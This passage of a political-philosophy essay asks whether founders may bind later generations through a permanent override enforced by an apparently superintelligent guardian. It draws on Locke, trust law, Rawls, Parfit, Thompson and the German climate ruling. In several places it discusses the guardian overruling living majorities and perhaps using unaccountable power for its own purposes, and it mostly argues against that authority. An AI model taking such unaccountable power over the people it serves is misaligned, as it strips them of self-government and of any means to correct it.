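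The people living under an override did not confer the trust, because those who did are dead. If founders and later generations are one people, the citizens of year 150 inherit the founders' right to judge the guardian and remove it for a breach. If the citizens are a new party, they cannot claim that right as the ones who appointed the guardian, but the founders also could not have committed them to the arrangement. The Constitutional Law Foundation's *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution, The Stewardship Doctrine* quotes Locke's view that a man "cannot by any Compact whatsoever, bind his children or Posterity". So Locke's theory does not support a guardian that later people cannot remove, whether or not they and the founders are one people.

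Locke also wanted people to be able to use the remedy. He wrote that telling them they may resist once their chains are on is "rather Mockery than Relief", and that they have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. When no judge on earth can settle the matter, they may "appeal to Heaven", by which he meant taking up arms, but that right would be worthless against a guardian too strong to resist.

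Locke offers some support to the minority in case A, whom the majority wants to strip of legal protection. He argued that legislators break their trust when they make any part of the community arbitrary masters of other people's lives, liberties or fortunes. The vote in case A would be a breach of that kind. But he held that the right to respond belongs to the body of the people, or to any single person who has been wronged, and not to a standing power that an earlier generation had chosen.

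### Parents and grown children

Locke's account of parents looks more promising for the founders, because children do not appoint their parents either. In chapter VI of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he derived parental power from the duty to care for children who cannot yet reason for themselves. The power belongs to whoever provides that care, so a foster father who brings up an abandoned child acquires it, and a natural father who stops caring for his child loses it. Children never confer this power, but it is held for their good, and Locke thought it entirely legitimate.

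Locke also thought a child's subjection was temporary. He compared it to swaddling clothes, which age and reason loosen until they drop off. Father and son become equally free at the age of discretion, normally 21 in the English law of his day. Locke asked whether a mother could make standing rules "of perpetual obligation" to govern her children's property and liberty for the rest of their lives, and plainly expected the answer no. Grown children still owe their parents honour and support, but this duty gives nobody the authority to make laws for them. Similarly, if the founders left the people of year 150 rich and safe, those people would owe them gratitude, but this wouldn't give the founders authority to make laws for them.

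Locke held that a person comes of age when he can understand the law he lives under and keep within it, even if his father is still much wiser. He allowed that people who never gain the use of reason stay under the care of others for life, and a defender might extend this to all of humanity, since everybody is a child next to a superintelligence. But Locke's standard doesn't depend on how a person's understanding compares with his guardian's. He also applied it to rulers, writing that a son should be free "just when his monarch is of age to govern." By that test, if the people of year 150 are too childish to decide about their own future, the founders were too childish to write the instruction. The guardian's superior knowledge would be a good reason to listen to it, but founders who trusted their own judgement enough to bind others are badly placed to say that later people must defer to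 it.

Locke said that a law hardly counts as confinement if it "hedges us in only from bogs and precipices", and a defender could describe an override in the same way. But Locke was explaining how law can make a person free, and in the same passage he defined freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary will. If people can see the precipice for themselves, the hedge barely restricts them. In case D, they have debated for years and decided that there is no precipice, so the only reason for the override is the founders' opinion that there is one.

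### Three rules for private trusts

Courts have had to decide what happens when the beneficiaries of a private trust grow up and want something other than what the settlor ordered. In *Saunders v. Vautier*, a High Court of Chancery case, Richard Wright had left £2,000 of East India Company stock in trust for his great-nephew, Daniel Wright Vautier. The trustees were to accumulate the income and hand everything over when Daniel reached 25. He turned 21 in March 1841, was about to marry, and asked for the stock at once. The Lord Chancellor held that the stock already belonged to Daniel and that he could have it.

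The rule has since grown to let beneficiaries end a trust against its terms if they are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to all of the property, and agree unanimously (Wilde 2023, *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications*). A settlor cannot exclude this power simply by forbidding its use. Judges have never settled why the rule exists. Some say that people may do what they like with their own property, and others that it is pointless to make them wait for something they could sell today. In 1895 the House of Lords kept the rule mainly because it was too well established to question. Wilde argues that courts have some discretion to refuse beneficiaries' requests to end a trust, so the rule is weak support for any absolute right to reject inherited terms.

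American law took the opposite position. In *Claflin v. Claflin*, decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in 1889, Wilbur Claflin had left his son Adelbert a third of the residue of his personal estate, with $10,000 payable at 21, $10,000 at 25 and the balance at 30. Adelbert took the first payment and sued for the rest before he was 25. Although nobody else had any interest in the money, the court made him wait, reasoning that a man may dispose of his own property with whatever restrictions he likes, so long as they do not break the law or offend public policy. Getzler (2009), in *Transplantation and Mutation in Anglo-American Trust Law*, notes the paradox that republican America gave the dead more control over property than aristocratic England did.

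The third rule limits how far into the future a settlor can control property. According to the official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, English judges developed the rule against perpetuities in the late seventeenth century to curb one generation's control over how later ones used property. The classic rule requires it to be certain from the start that a future interest in property will "vest", meaning that somebody will definitely own it, no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift takes effect. The rule does not directly limit how long trustees may hold property.

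Suppose a woman dies in 1900 and leaves a fund in trust for her grandson Thomas, born in 1889, with orders to pay him at 30. Under the Saunders rule, he can demand the whole fund when he comes of age in 1910. Under the Claflin rule, he must wait until 1919. The perpetuities rule does not apply, because the fund has belonged to him since 1900.

Suppose the grandmother instead gave Thomas only the income for his life, and left the fund to the first of his children to reach 21. This satisfies the perpetuities rule. If Thomas dies in 1950, any child he leaves will turn 21 by 1971. A gift to the first of his descendants to become a doctor would fail, since that might not happen until 2050. In 1910 Thomas has no children, and he cannot use the Saunders rule because the fund may go to people who do not yet exist and so cannot agree. If a daughter born in 1925 turns 21 in 1946, she and Thomas together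 own everything and can end the trust if they both want to. Under the Claflin rule, they would still have to respect any unfulfilled purpose of the grandmother's.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The 60% majority in year 150 does not meet the conditions of the Saunders rule. Its members are adults of sound mind, but another 40% disagree, and people born in year 200 also have a stake. For as long as an override lasts, the people alive at the time are in the position of Thomas in 1910, so a defender could say that trust law supports the guardian.

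In a family trust, however, the wait ends, because the perpetuities rule ensures that the property reaches its final owners within a limited time, and they can then agree to end the trust. Humanity has no foreseeable last beneficiary. Each generation would have to wait for the next to agree, so a rule meant to protect unborn children would keep the founders' terms in force indefinitely after their deaths. Getzler describes a similar pattern on a small scale in English families, which spread interests across so many relatives that unanimity became impractical, and then pressed each new generation to tie up the estate again.

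People not yet born have agreed neither to keep a trust nor to end it, so their absence does not favour the founders' terms. English law lets a court consent for them. Under the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*, a court may approve changing or even revoking a trust on behalf of "any person unborn", provided that the change would benefit that person. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases* describes a case in which the court gave this approval for unborn children, despite evidence that the change went against the settlor's intentions for the adult beneficiaries. The Alberta Law Reform Institute proposed a broader role for judges, who would weigh the donor's wishes against those of the people receiving the gift. An override that gave nobody the power to agree to changes for the unborn would be more rigid than an English family trust.

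The rule against perpetuities gives the later generation a reason to be suspicious of very long control, but no particular date on which an override should lapse. If the last person alive at the founding died in year 110, the classic period would end in year 131. It would reach year 150 only if somebody alive in year 0 survived until year 129. The 2009 Act replaced the classic period with a fixed one of 125 years, which would also have run out by year 150. But lawmakers choose these numbers for convenience, and some would rather have none. In *Rule against Perpetuities and Cognate Rules* (2000), Ireland's Law Reform Commission thought it reasonable to curb control by the dead, but recommended abolishing the rule because it struck down harmless gifts.

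The Claflin rule is the founders' best precedent, but it depends on a gift. Wilbur Claflin was giving away his own money, and Adelbert lost only early possession of it. Adelbert could sell his interest, his creditors could seize it, and he was otherwise as free as anybody else. The people of year 150 would lose control over their own laws, and they could neither sell their position nor decline it. Adelbert's trustees also answered to a court independent of them and of his father. A guardian with the last word on its own conduct would answer to no such court.

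### Trustees of the democratic process

The political theorist Dennis Thompson avoids several of these problems by giving trustees a much narrower responsibility. *Representing Future Generations* (Thompson 2010) starts from what he calls presentism, the tendency of democracies to favour the living over people who will have to live with the results. Because the living know too little about what later people will want, Thompson does not ask them to look after those people's whole welfare. But they can be fairly confident that later people will need some way of deciding together, so he wants each generation to act as a trustee of the democratic process.

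Thompson offers two standards. The less demanding one adapts Locke's condition that anyone taking land from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others. A generation should leave its successors at least as much capacity for collective decision as it has itself. Under the more demanding standard, it should increase their control as far as it can without reducing its own. Both allow only the constraints on later majorities that are needed to make them competent, meaning able to form a settled and adequately informed judgement. Thompson wants later people to be free to choose proportional representation, more referendums, or a parliamentary system in place of a presidential one, and to change what counts as a majority.

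This supports some entrenchment without assuming that one people lasts through time. It also fits Holmes's point that a group needs a settled procedure before it can decide anything. But Thompson gives his trustees little power, and even that is speculative. They could temporarily stop a measure that would seriously impair democracy in future, and an independent court would then review their challenge. They could make governments publish statements justifying any harm to later people's democratic capacities. They could also recommend a constitutional convention, so that the living can free themselves from outdated restrictions.

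A body like this in year 0 would have good reason to examine the override itself, since Thompson's examples of what it should challenge include a legislature that unduly limits the discretion of future majorities. It would probably conclude, as Pellegrino's principle implies, that an override against abolishing elections could be permissible but one that covers case D would not be.

Thompson admits that later people cannot hold these trustees to account, because the trustees will be gone before many of those people are born. He proposes defining the role so that trustees have reasons to side with future citizens. He thinks trustees are more likely to have too little power to do any good than to have enough to use it for their own purposes. But he was writing about commissions and citizens' assemblies. With a superintelligent guardian, the second danger would be the more likely one, which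 makes the lack of accountability much more serious.

Hyams (2022) substitutes hypothetical acceptance, arguing that representatives of future people can be legitimate if they meet criteria those people would accept. That could justify letting someone speak for the citizens of year 150 while the founders decide. Once year 150 arrives, those citizens can speak for themselves, and a representative who kept overruling them would no longer be doing that job. The guardian could still claim to represent people not yet born, but so could the citizens, who are in the same position towards their successors as the founders were towards them.

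### A state that holds its power in trust

In *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011), the legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent tries to explain political authority without appealing to consent. He treats the state as a fiduciary, someone who holds discretionary power over another person's affairs and must use it on that person's behalf. One of his models is the parent, who Kant argued owes a child care because the child was brought into the world without being asked. People who live under a state are similarly exposed to powers they cannot exercise for themselves, such as making and enforcing law. The state may hold those powers only on terms that respect each subject as a free and equal person.

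If this is right, trusteeship over people who never conferred it has no special defect, because hardly anyone conferred power on the state they live under. Case A is also clear under this theory. A state owes its duties to every subject, so it cannot strip 5% of them of legal protection and claim to be acting on their behalf.

Yet the people of year 150 already have a state that owes them the same duties. Fox-Decent's theory can show that this state betrays its trust in case A, but a trustee's breach does not make every well-meaning outsider the new trustee. The defender has to explain why the replacement should be a guardian chosen by the dead, and not a court, the outvoted 40% or the minority itself. The defender might answer that in year 150 only the guardian will be strong enough. That would give the guardian a reason to help people who are being wronged, but not general authority to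 supervise the people who wronged them. If the guardian did take on that authority, it would owe the majority fiduciary duties too.

### When trusteeship becomes paternalism

Paternalism means overriding a competent person's choice for that person's own good. A trustee who keeps Thomas from spending the fund that will go to his children is not paternalistic, because the money is not all his. The court in *Claflin* was paternalistic, at least in part, because it reasoned that Adelbert was less likely to spend the money while the trustees held it. Whether an override is paternalistic depends on whom it protects and from whom.

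In case A, the objection from paternalism has no force, because the guardian would protect the minority from the majority. Stopping people from harming others does not treat them like children. Trusteeship explains part of what is wrong with the vote, because a trustee may not sacrifice one beneficiary to please the rest. Thompson's version helps only so far as the minority's loss damages the democratic process. It may well do so, since people without legal protection can hardly campaign or vote safely. But the wrong to them would be just as great if elections ran smoothly, so Thompson's version does not account for it.

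Case B fits Thompson's principle best, as it did Pellegrino's, because voters who permanently abolish elections do not leave their successors "enough, and as good". A guardian that stopped them only for their own sake would be acting paternalistically, but it can also act for the 40% who want to keep voting and for everyone born later. If the majority instead suspended elections for five years during an emergency and kept a reliable way to restore them, a delay and a review would be more fitting than a veto. Permanent abolition may leave nobody able to reverse it, so delay alone would not protect anyone.

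The majority in case C is like Thomas, whose life interest lets him spend the income but requires him to leave the fund. The comparison is attractive for a resource that many generations need, and it involves no paternalism, because the guardian restrains one group of people to protect another. But a will defined Thomas's share, whereas the founders could not divide up the resource by their own decision, since they did not make it and had no better title to it than anyone else. Whether the people of year 150 may use only a share depends on what they owe the unborn as a matter of justice. Thompson's trustees would step in only if losing the resource would also leave later people unable to govern themselves.

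In case D, the people the guardian stops are mostly the people it claims to protect. They are adults, they have argued about the change for a long time, and nobody has to undergo it. The founders might well be right that it would ruin them, and a superintelligent guardian might even be able to prove it, but being right doesn't make someone a trustee of other adults' lives. A defender of the override needs a further fact, for instance that somebody has manipulated the voters, that their children would inherit the change without choosing it, or that it would destroy their ability to reason or to change their minds. Each of these would make case D more like one of the other cases, and the defender would have to show that it holds for the people of year 150 and the change they actually propose, which the founders could not have examined. Without such a fact, a trustee that wanted the decision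 to be settled and well informed could warn people, publish its evidence and perhaps delay the change while they considered that evidence. If they still wanted the change, the trustee would have to let them go ahead.

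## Binding one generation for the sake of those after it

How much of a scarce resource the people of year 150 may use depends on what they owe to people born later. A defender of the override can argue from that obligation without appealing to trusteeship. The argument then involves three generations: the founders, the people of year 150, and the people of year 250, whom hardly anyone alive in year 150 will live to meet.

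Suppose the resource in case C is an underground reservoir holding 1,000 units of water. Rain adds 10 units a year and people have always pumped 10, so the level has never fallen. The majority of year 150 votes to pump 60 a year, which would empty the reservoir in 20 years. The argument for stopping them has four premises:

1. The founders owe justice to the people of year 250.
2. The people of year 150 could defeat what the founders owe, by using it up first.
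3. Only a constraint on the people of year 150 would prevent this.
4. The founders have the standing to impose that constraint.

Each generation counts here as a separate party with claims of its own, so the argument does not need a collective self.

### What the founders owe to year 250

The best-known account of what one generation owes another is John Rawls's just savings principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it, including which generation they belonged to. They must decide how much each generation should save for the next. Since they might live early, when everybody is poor, they will not want a rate that starves the early generations, but they will not want a rate of zero either, because they might live late. Rawls later added that they must choose a principle they would want every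 earlier generation to have followed.

Rawls counted knowledge, skills and culture as savings, along with factories and machines. The point of saving is to create just institutions and keep them going. Once those institutions are secure, a society's duty is only to maintain them and the material base they rest on, not to make its successors richer. There is also a case against saving more than justice requires, since the surplus could have helped the poorest members of the generation that saved it.

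On this account, the people of year 250 have a claim to enough water, or an adequate substitute, to sustain a just society. But Rawls describes a chain in which each generation provides for its successors. The founders have arguably done their part once they hand on a full reservoir and decent institutions. If the people of year 150 then empty it, they are the ones who have failed in their duty. Justifying the override requires the stronger claim that the founders owe a duty directly to the people of year 250, and have not fulfilled it if they can foresee that failure and easily prevent it. That seems right in some cases. A man who leaves his granddaughter's school fees with a son he knows to be a gambler has not done all he should. The founders' case is weaker, though, because the son has no claim on the fees, whereas the people of year 150 need water too.

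Another difficulty is that perhaps nobody in year 250 can say that the pumping made her worse off. A decision to pump the reservoir dry affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later would have been a different child. After a century, few of the people alive would have existed if the vote had gone the other way. If those born into the dry country have lives worth living, the pumping has not harmed them, because they would not have existed without it. Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

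The override also changes who is born. When the guardian stops the pumping, the people who would have gone thirsty in year 250 never exist, so the people who drink the water that year are not people it saved from thirst.

A defender of the override cannot answer the complaint about subjection by appealing to non-identity. Probably nobody alive in year 150 would have existed if the founders had not adopted the override, so nobody bound by it can say that it made her worse off. But the complaint does not depend on her being worse off. A man born into slavery may owe his existence to the institution that brought his parents together, and it still wrongs him. Besides, if non-identity ruled out complaints from the people of year 150, it would also rule out complaints from the people of year 250, and the defender would lose the first premise.

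The way out is to frame the duty as making sure that whoever lives in year 250 has what justice requires. A generation can fail in that duty without making any particular person worse off than she would otherwise have been. Rawls's principle already has this form, since it sets what a generation must pass on without reference to who will receive it. But this answer weakens the comparison with theft, because when the guardian turns off the pumps, living people lose water they would otherwise have had, and the benefit goes to whoever happens to be born. Turning off the pumps is easier to justify if later people are owed what they need for a decent life in a just society than if they are owed an equal share of everything the founders had.

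### Why a later majority might default

The Portuguese constitutional judge Almeida Ribeiro (2022), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, traces the short-sightedness of democracies to four structural features. People who do not exist yet have no elected representatives. They cannot vote anybody out. A majority of the living might be a minority if every affected generation could vote. And the devices that limit a passing majority, such as fixed terms of office, do not help, because power passes only to other living people.

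Climate policy gives some evidence that this matters in practice. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* that global emissions are still rising although 190 countries have pledged to move towards net zero, and that the final text of the 2025 climate conference in Brazil did not mention phasing out fossil fuels. This shows that ordinary politics gives living people little reason to stop what they are doing if they want to continue. It doesn't prove that the majority of year 150 will default, since earlier majorities in the example faced the same temptations and left the reservoir full.

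Defenders of constitutional provisions for future people claim three gains from them. The first is protection against short-sightedness. Preserving forests or funding early education imposes burdens now for benefits that come later, so a politician facing an election is tempted to leave it to a successor. A constitutional provision takes the final decision away from elected officials, or at least makes it harder for them to depart from what it requires.

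The second gain is coordination. A generation willing to save water may hesitate if it expects its grandchildren to waste what it saved, just as a company may hesitate to cut its emissions if its competitors won't. A rule that is hard to repeal gives some assurance that others will do their share. The third gain is a signal. People who do not yet exist are easy to overlook, and placing their interests alongside basic rights shows citizens that those interests count. The signal is credible because honouring the commitment requires sacrifice. A constitutional rule can also make a vague duty easier to check, for example by setting a ceiling on public debt.

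In 1997, Chile's Supreme Court struck down the government's approval of a US-based company's $350 million plan to log 270,000 hectares of forest in Tierra del Fuego. The court ruled that the approval threatened the constitutional right to live in an environment free from contamination, which the judges read as protecting future generations as well as present ones.

A guardian would strengthen the first two gains. No election could influence it, and people who saved could be nearly certain that their successors would not squander what they had saved. I am less confident that it would strengthen the third, because citizens who know that a machine will stop them from going too far may think less about how far they ought to go.

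 The signal might fade precisely because the protection worked.

These gains come with two drawbacks. Founders know little about the distant future, so their rule may stop fitting people's interests and circumstances, and the harder it is to change, the longer the misfit lasts. The rule also limits generational sovereignty, even if it fits perfectly. Both drawbacks fall on the people the rule is meant to help, which is why *Constitutions and Future Generations* calls constitutions a "double-edged sword". The override protects the people of year 250 before they are born but binds them once they are alive, when the guardian starts protecting the people of year 350 from them.

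Gosseries (2014), in *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity*, holds that concern for later generations can sometimes justify making a constitution hard for them to change. He separates rigidity within a generation from rigidity between generations. Founders who make a rule hard for themselves to change give up some of their own freedom. When the rule outlives them, it limits people who had no part in making it, and only a benefit to even later generations could make up for that. Gosseries (2016), in *Generational Sovereignty*, adds that most proposed institutions for future people would distribute effective political sovereignty more fairly while restricting jurisdictional sovereignty only a little. Roughly, people with no water have little effective sovereignty because they have few real choices, whatever jurisdictional powers their parliament has on paper. An override that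 cannot be amended takes away much more jurisdictional sovereignty than those proposals do.

A constraint is also unlikely to be the only measure that would work. The founders could invest in desalination, or leave knowledge, which the people of year 150 can use without depleting it. They could set up a commissioner for future generations, though Averchenkova and colleagues find that most such bodies rely on advocacy and reports and have no binding authority. They also conclude that no single reform can overcome short-termism, and recommend combining constitutional safeguards with parliamentary procedures, independent oversight and public participation. The third premise therefore holds only where the loss would be grave and permanent and these milder measures would probably fail.

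### Why the founders should be the ones to decide

The people of year 150 have the same duty to the people of year 250 as the founders did, and they know far more about how to carry it out. They know how many people there are, how much water a farm needs, and whether anyone has found a cheap way to take salt out of seawater. The founders had to guess all this 150 years ahead, so it is unclear why their decision should prevail.

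Even if the founders owe a great deal to people in year 250, that does not by itself give them a right to command people in year 150, because owing something to one person doesn't confer authority over another. Gosseries similarly separates justice from legitimacy in his 2021 article on ruling the future. He points out that a country deciding whether to keep a nuclear power station running may owe a great deal to people across the border, even if democratic legitimacy does not require giving them a say.

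A better answer is that the people of year 150 are judges in their own cause. They will drink the extra water, while the founders will be dead and gain nothing either way. This gives the founders a real but limited advantage. Almeida Ribeiro's four features also describe the founders, whom nobody in year 250 elected or can vote out. The founders are disinterested only about water they were never going to use, and they could write a rule that starts to hurt after their deaths. Constitution-making doesn't guarantee careful thought either. In 2011, Spain's parliament put a debt limit into the constitution with little discussion and no referendum, using a draft written in August, while most citizens were on holiday.

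The founders could tell a superintelligent guardian to make sure that year 250 has enough water, and leave it to work out in year 150 how much that is. This might seem to combine the founders' distance with up-to-date knowledge, and human judges could not be as impartial, since they drink the same water as everybody else. But leaving more open means the founders decide less. The guardian would judge that 60 units a year is too much, and the founders' having no stake in the water does not give the guardian a right to make that judgement.

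Coming first does not give the founders standing to bind later generations either. If it did, people living 150 years before them could have bound them too, perhaps by forbidding them to build a guardian. If instead every generation may restrain the next for the sake of the one after, then the people of year 150 may restrain those of year 250 for the sake of those of year 350, and a permanent override takes that power from them.

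The philosopher Allen Buchanan has argued that an institution's legitimacy depends partly on how badly people would fare without it. If the alternative is a country without water, some loss of self-government may be worth accepting, and imposing that loss does less damage to the override's legitimacy. This is the strongest support for the fourth premise, but it supports having some constraint without showing that the founders should write it. We must also compare the override with the institutions the country would otherwise have in year 150. If the courts of that time would stop the pumping anyway, the override adds little except that nobody can overrule it.

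Gosseries thinks that justice can require a generation to leave its successors certain decision-making processes and fundamental rights, and can sometimes justify rigidity, but he denies that successors are bound as a matter of legitimacy. On this view, people in year 150 who found a way round the guardian would not wrong the founders, but they would wrong the people of year 250 if they went on to empty the reservoir. Their duty not to empty it would exist without the founders' instruction, which can only help to enforce it.

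People alive at the time could also enforce the duty. Almeida Ribeiro proposes that courts treat future generations as an endangered minority and apply stricter scrutiny to laws that affect them. He regards a 2021 German ruling as a model.

### The German climate order

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019 required a cut in greenhouse gas emissions of at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, and set yearly limits for each sector until then. For the years after 2030, it required only that the government set further limits in 2025. People living in Germany, some of them children, challenged the Act, as did two environmental associations and 15 people in Bangladesh and Nepal.

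The Federal Constitutional Court gave its reasons in *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). Article 20a of the German constitution requires the state to look after the environment on which life depends, partly for the sake of people not yet born. Parliament had specified this duty by adopting the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. That goal leaves Germany a finite budget of carbon dioxide emissions. Since nobody knows how to remove the gas from the air on a large scale, every tonne emitted before 2030 leaves less to emit afterwards.

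Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so if Germany used most of its carbon budget by 2030, later governments would have to quickly restrict nearly every kind of freedom. The complainants called this an "emergency stop". The court held that fundamental rights are "intertemporal guarantees of freedom", which protect people today against a law that pushes too much of the burden onto later years. One generation may not consume large parts of the budget, make little effort to cut emissions, and leave its successors to make drastic cuts.

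The complainants won only in part. The court held that the Act breached the constitution because it lacked an adequate plan for the years after 2030. It gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to supply one and left the existing targets in force. It did not find that the state had failed in its duty to protect the complainants from climate change, or that the 2030 target breached Article 20a. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the emissions the Act allowed by 2030 would have largely used up the budget calculated by the government's environmental advisers, but that calculation was too uncertain for the court to find a breach on that basis.

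The order restrains only the living, for the sake of later generations. Judges told the parliament of their own day to plan ahead, in a case that living people had brought about their own future freedom. The Federal Constitutional Court said that the complainants were not asserting the rights of the unborn, who as yet have none. The state's duty to protect future generations is "objective", meaning that no individual holds a matching right. The order therefore supports the view that justice to later people can limit a majority, but it does not show that a dead generation may impose the limit.

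The court's reasoning relies partly on a rule that later Germans will inherit. Part of the burden after 2030 exists because the court expects that Article 20a will still be in force then, requiring ever stricter cuts. Gosseries quotes the court's phrases and leaves open whether they imply that the present can rule the future. Behrendt's *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit* (2024) finds weaknesses in the court's account of an intertemporal guarantee. But later Germans can amend Article 20a, and the court holds that it must be balanced against other constitutional interests. Parliament must also keep environmental law in line with new scientific findings.

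The court's principle also applies to founders. Suppose they pumped 60 units a year for the rest of their lives and told the guardian to hold everyone afterwards to 10. Later generations would then make all the sacrifices needed to protect year 250, much as the German parliament had left the hardest cuts to the years after 2030. An override that protects a resource can be fair only if the founders live under the same limit from year 0.

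### How much water the guardian may protect

The founders in the example did keep to 10 units a year, but whether the guardian may stop the majority of year 150 still depends on what the water is for and what that majority will leave behind.

Suppose first that the majority wants to grow a profitable export crop and has no plan for when the water runs out. People in year 250 would have nothing to drink, and nobody could refill the reservoir in time, because rain would take a century to do it. The argument fits this case best, because the majority is defeating a basic claim to water for a gain it could do without.

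Now suppose the majority will use the extra water and the money it brings to build desalination plants, which will supply 60 units a year for as long as anyone maintains them. People in year 250 would be better off than if nobody had touched the reservoir. An instruction never to pump more than 10 units would block the plan and hurt the people it was meant to protect. Rawls's principle would permit the plan, provided the plants are reliable and the majority actually builds them.

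In a third version, a drought has struck and the people of year 150 need all 60 units to survive. They have the same basic claim to water as the people of year 250, and the founders had no right to rank the unborn above the living. A guardian that let people die of thirst to keep the reservoir full would be treating the living merely as a means of passing water to later generations. It could reasonably insist on rationing and a search for other supplies, but the argument from justice gives it no reason to prefer one generation's survival to another's.

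Most real disputes would lie between these. Suppose that people in year 250 could manage with a reserve of 400 units and the yearly rainfall. The majority could then pump 60 units a year for 12 years, lowering the reservoir by 600 units, before having to return to 10 units a year. During those 12 years the guardian would have no grounds to intervene. It could publish its measurements and warn people that the limit was approaching, which would give them time to change their minds. The argument supports letting the founders set a minimum level for the reservoir, but not letting them decide how people use the water above it.

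The political theorist Kristian Ekeli has proposed a similar limit, under which constitutions would protect only the natural resources that future people need to meet their basic physiological needs. These needs change little over time, so the founders' ignorance does less damage. The limit gives later people no more power to change the rule, but the rule covers fewer decisions.

A floor makes less sense for a nonrenewable resource, such as an ore. If every generation had to leave the stock intact for the next, nobody could ever use it. Dividing the ore equally among generations is no better when their number is unknown, because each share shrinks towards nothing as the number grows. A generation can instead pass on an equivalent, such as a substitute material or the knowledge of how to do without the ore. Only the people using the ore can judge whether they have found an equivalent, so the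 founders' case for deciding in advance is weakest here.

Even in the export-crop version, the fourth premise holds only in a reduced form. The founders kept to the limit themselves, the need is basic, the loss would last for generations, and we may suppose that no court or parliament in year 150 will act, so a guardian that maintains the floor has a serious claim to legitimacy. But that claim comes from what the people of year 250 need, and it would be just as strong if the people of year 149 had built the guardian. The founders contribute by having protection in place when it is needed.

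### Elections and human motives

The argument is stronger in case B, where the majority would take away the power of people in year 250 to govern themselves. The founders' ignorance matters much less here because, as Thompson pointed out, later people will need some way to make decisions together, whatever else they want. Averchenkova and colleagues describe protecting future people as preserving the conditions in which they can make meaningful choices, and elections fit that description at least as well as a stable climate does. People in year 250 can also accept the restraint without giving up anything they would need to govern themselves.

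Case D is different because it is not clear that anyone in year 250 loses something that justice guarantees. If the change to human motivation affects only the adults who choose it, there may be no third generation to protect. If children inherit it, they will grow up with motives the founders would have disliked, but the duty to pass on just institutions and their material base does not include passing on the founders' desires. The non-identity problem further weakens the founders' position, since the children might be glad of their motives and would probably not have existed without the change. The argument would apply if the change destroyed people's ability to cooperate on fair terms or to provide for their successors. It gives the founders no reason to block a change merely because they would not have wanted to become such people.

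## Basic rights as limits on every generation's authority

In case A, the people with most to lose are alive in year 150. They can object to the vote without mentioning trustees or anyone's grandchildren, because their complaint is that nobody was ever entitled to do this to them. A defender of the override can turn that complaint into an argument:

1. No majority has the authority to violate anyone's basic rights.
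2. Blocking a violation therefore takes nothing from the majority that it was entitled to.
3. Whoever blocks it does not need the majority's consent, whether the majority is his own people, a later generation or complete strangers.

If this limited-authority argument works, it answers the complaint about generational sovereignty. That complaint assumes the founders take a decision away from the people entitled to make it, but on this argument nobody was entitled to make it.

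### Where a majority's authority ends

*The Core of an Unqualified Case for Judicial Review* (Kaufman and Runnels, 2016) defends the power of courts to strike down laws that violate rights. Its argument starts from the idea that legitimate political power comes from the consent of the governed. People would never consent to being enslaved or disenfranchised, so a majority vote gives nobody the right to do that to them. Lack of consent can't be the whole explanation, because people who vote against a tax don't consent to it either, and they still have to pay.

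To explain the difference, Kaufman and Runnels draw on Ronald Dworkin's account of why people should obey laws they opposed. Friends owe each other honesty and loyalty without having formally agreed to it, but only while the friendship is mutual. Dworkin thought that citizens similarly owe obedience to common decisions if those decisions show equal concern for everybody. He also compared political authority to that of a referee at a chess tournament. The players accept his rulings on disputed rules only if he bases them on what kind of game chess is, so they would not owe obedience to a referee who awarded games to the better-dressed player. Someone who loses a vote on a tax is still a member whose interests counted, but the 5% in case A are not, because the vote leaves anyone free to rob or beat them.

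Equal respect depends partly on how a decision treats people, as Eisgruber (2012) puts it in *Democracy and Disagreement*, paraphrasing the political theorist Charles Beitz. A vote can therefore fail to show equal respect even if everyone took part and the count was honest. Kis makes a similar point about self-government, arguing that when a community violates the rights of some of its members, it splits into two groups, one of which rules the other. On that view, a 60% majority that violates the others' rights cannot defend its vote as self-government, because it is governing a separate group.

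### Why the argument needs no collective self

The limited-authority argument justifies a constraint on the ground that the person constrained had no right to do what it prevents. Unlike the self-binding argument, it does not depend on whose will the constraint came from. A burglar cannot complain that he never agreed to the lock, even if the owner who fitted it has died.

Kaufman and Runnels give up the Ulysses defence of entrenched rights, partly because the people who ratify a constitution cannot precommit later generations. They treat such rights as "incidental constraints", which bring the benefits of self-binding whatever the motives of those who introduced them. In their example, taken from Elster, elites have often set up second chambers of parliament to control popular majorities, but a second chamber also slows decisions and gives tempers time to cool, which may justify keeping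 it. This argument doesn't require a single self, but it shows only that a constraint is useful. People who doubt that a second chamber is useful can campaign to abolish it. An override gives them no such choice, so its defender must show more than good effects.

The limits also apply to the founders. They could not deny legal protection to a minority in their own time and instruct the guardian to continue denying it. They also could not tell the guardian to silence people who campaign against the override, because later generations have a right not to be silenced.

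### A limit does not appoint an enforcer

Even Jeremy Waldron, the best-known critic of entrenched rights, accepts that majorities have limited authority. In "The Constitutional Conception of Democracy," a chapter of *Law and Disagreement*, he argues that because a vote can change other people's legal position against their wishes, voters need a right to make such changes, much as a seller needs to own what he sells. He grants that some rights are surely necessary for any majority decision to be legitimate.

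Waldron denies that a majority's lack of a right to decide gives that right to anyone else. If only men can vote, and they vote on whether women may, he finds it plausible that a majority of men has no moral right to settle this for the whole community. But it does not follow that a monarch or a court has that right. He thinks such a society is in a "legitimacy-free zone", where the best people can do is hope that a legitimate democracy somehow emerges.

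The limited-authority argument shows that the majority may not strip the 5% of legal protection, but it doesn't show that the founders, or their guardian, may enforce the ban. Similarly, a landlord has no right to evict a tenant without notice, but a neighbour who hears about such an eviction doesn't gain the power to run the building. Dworkin's account doesn't close this gap. If people owe obedience only within a relationship of equal concern, the minority in case A need not obey the majority, but the majority has no such relationship with the founders and so owes their guardian no obedience.

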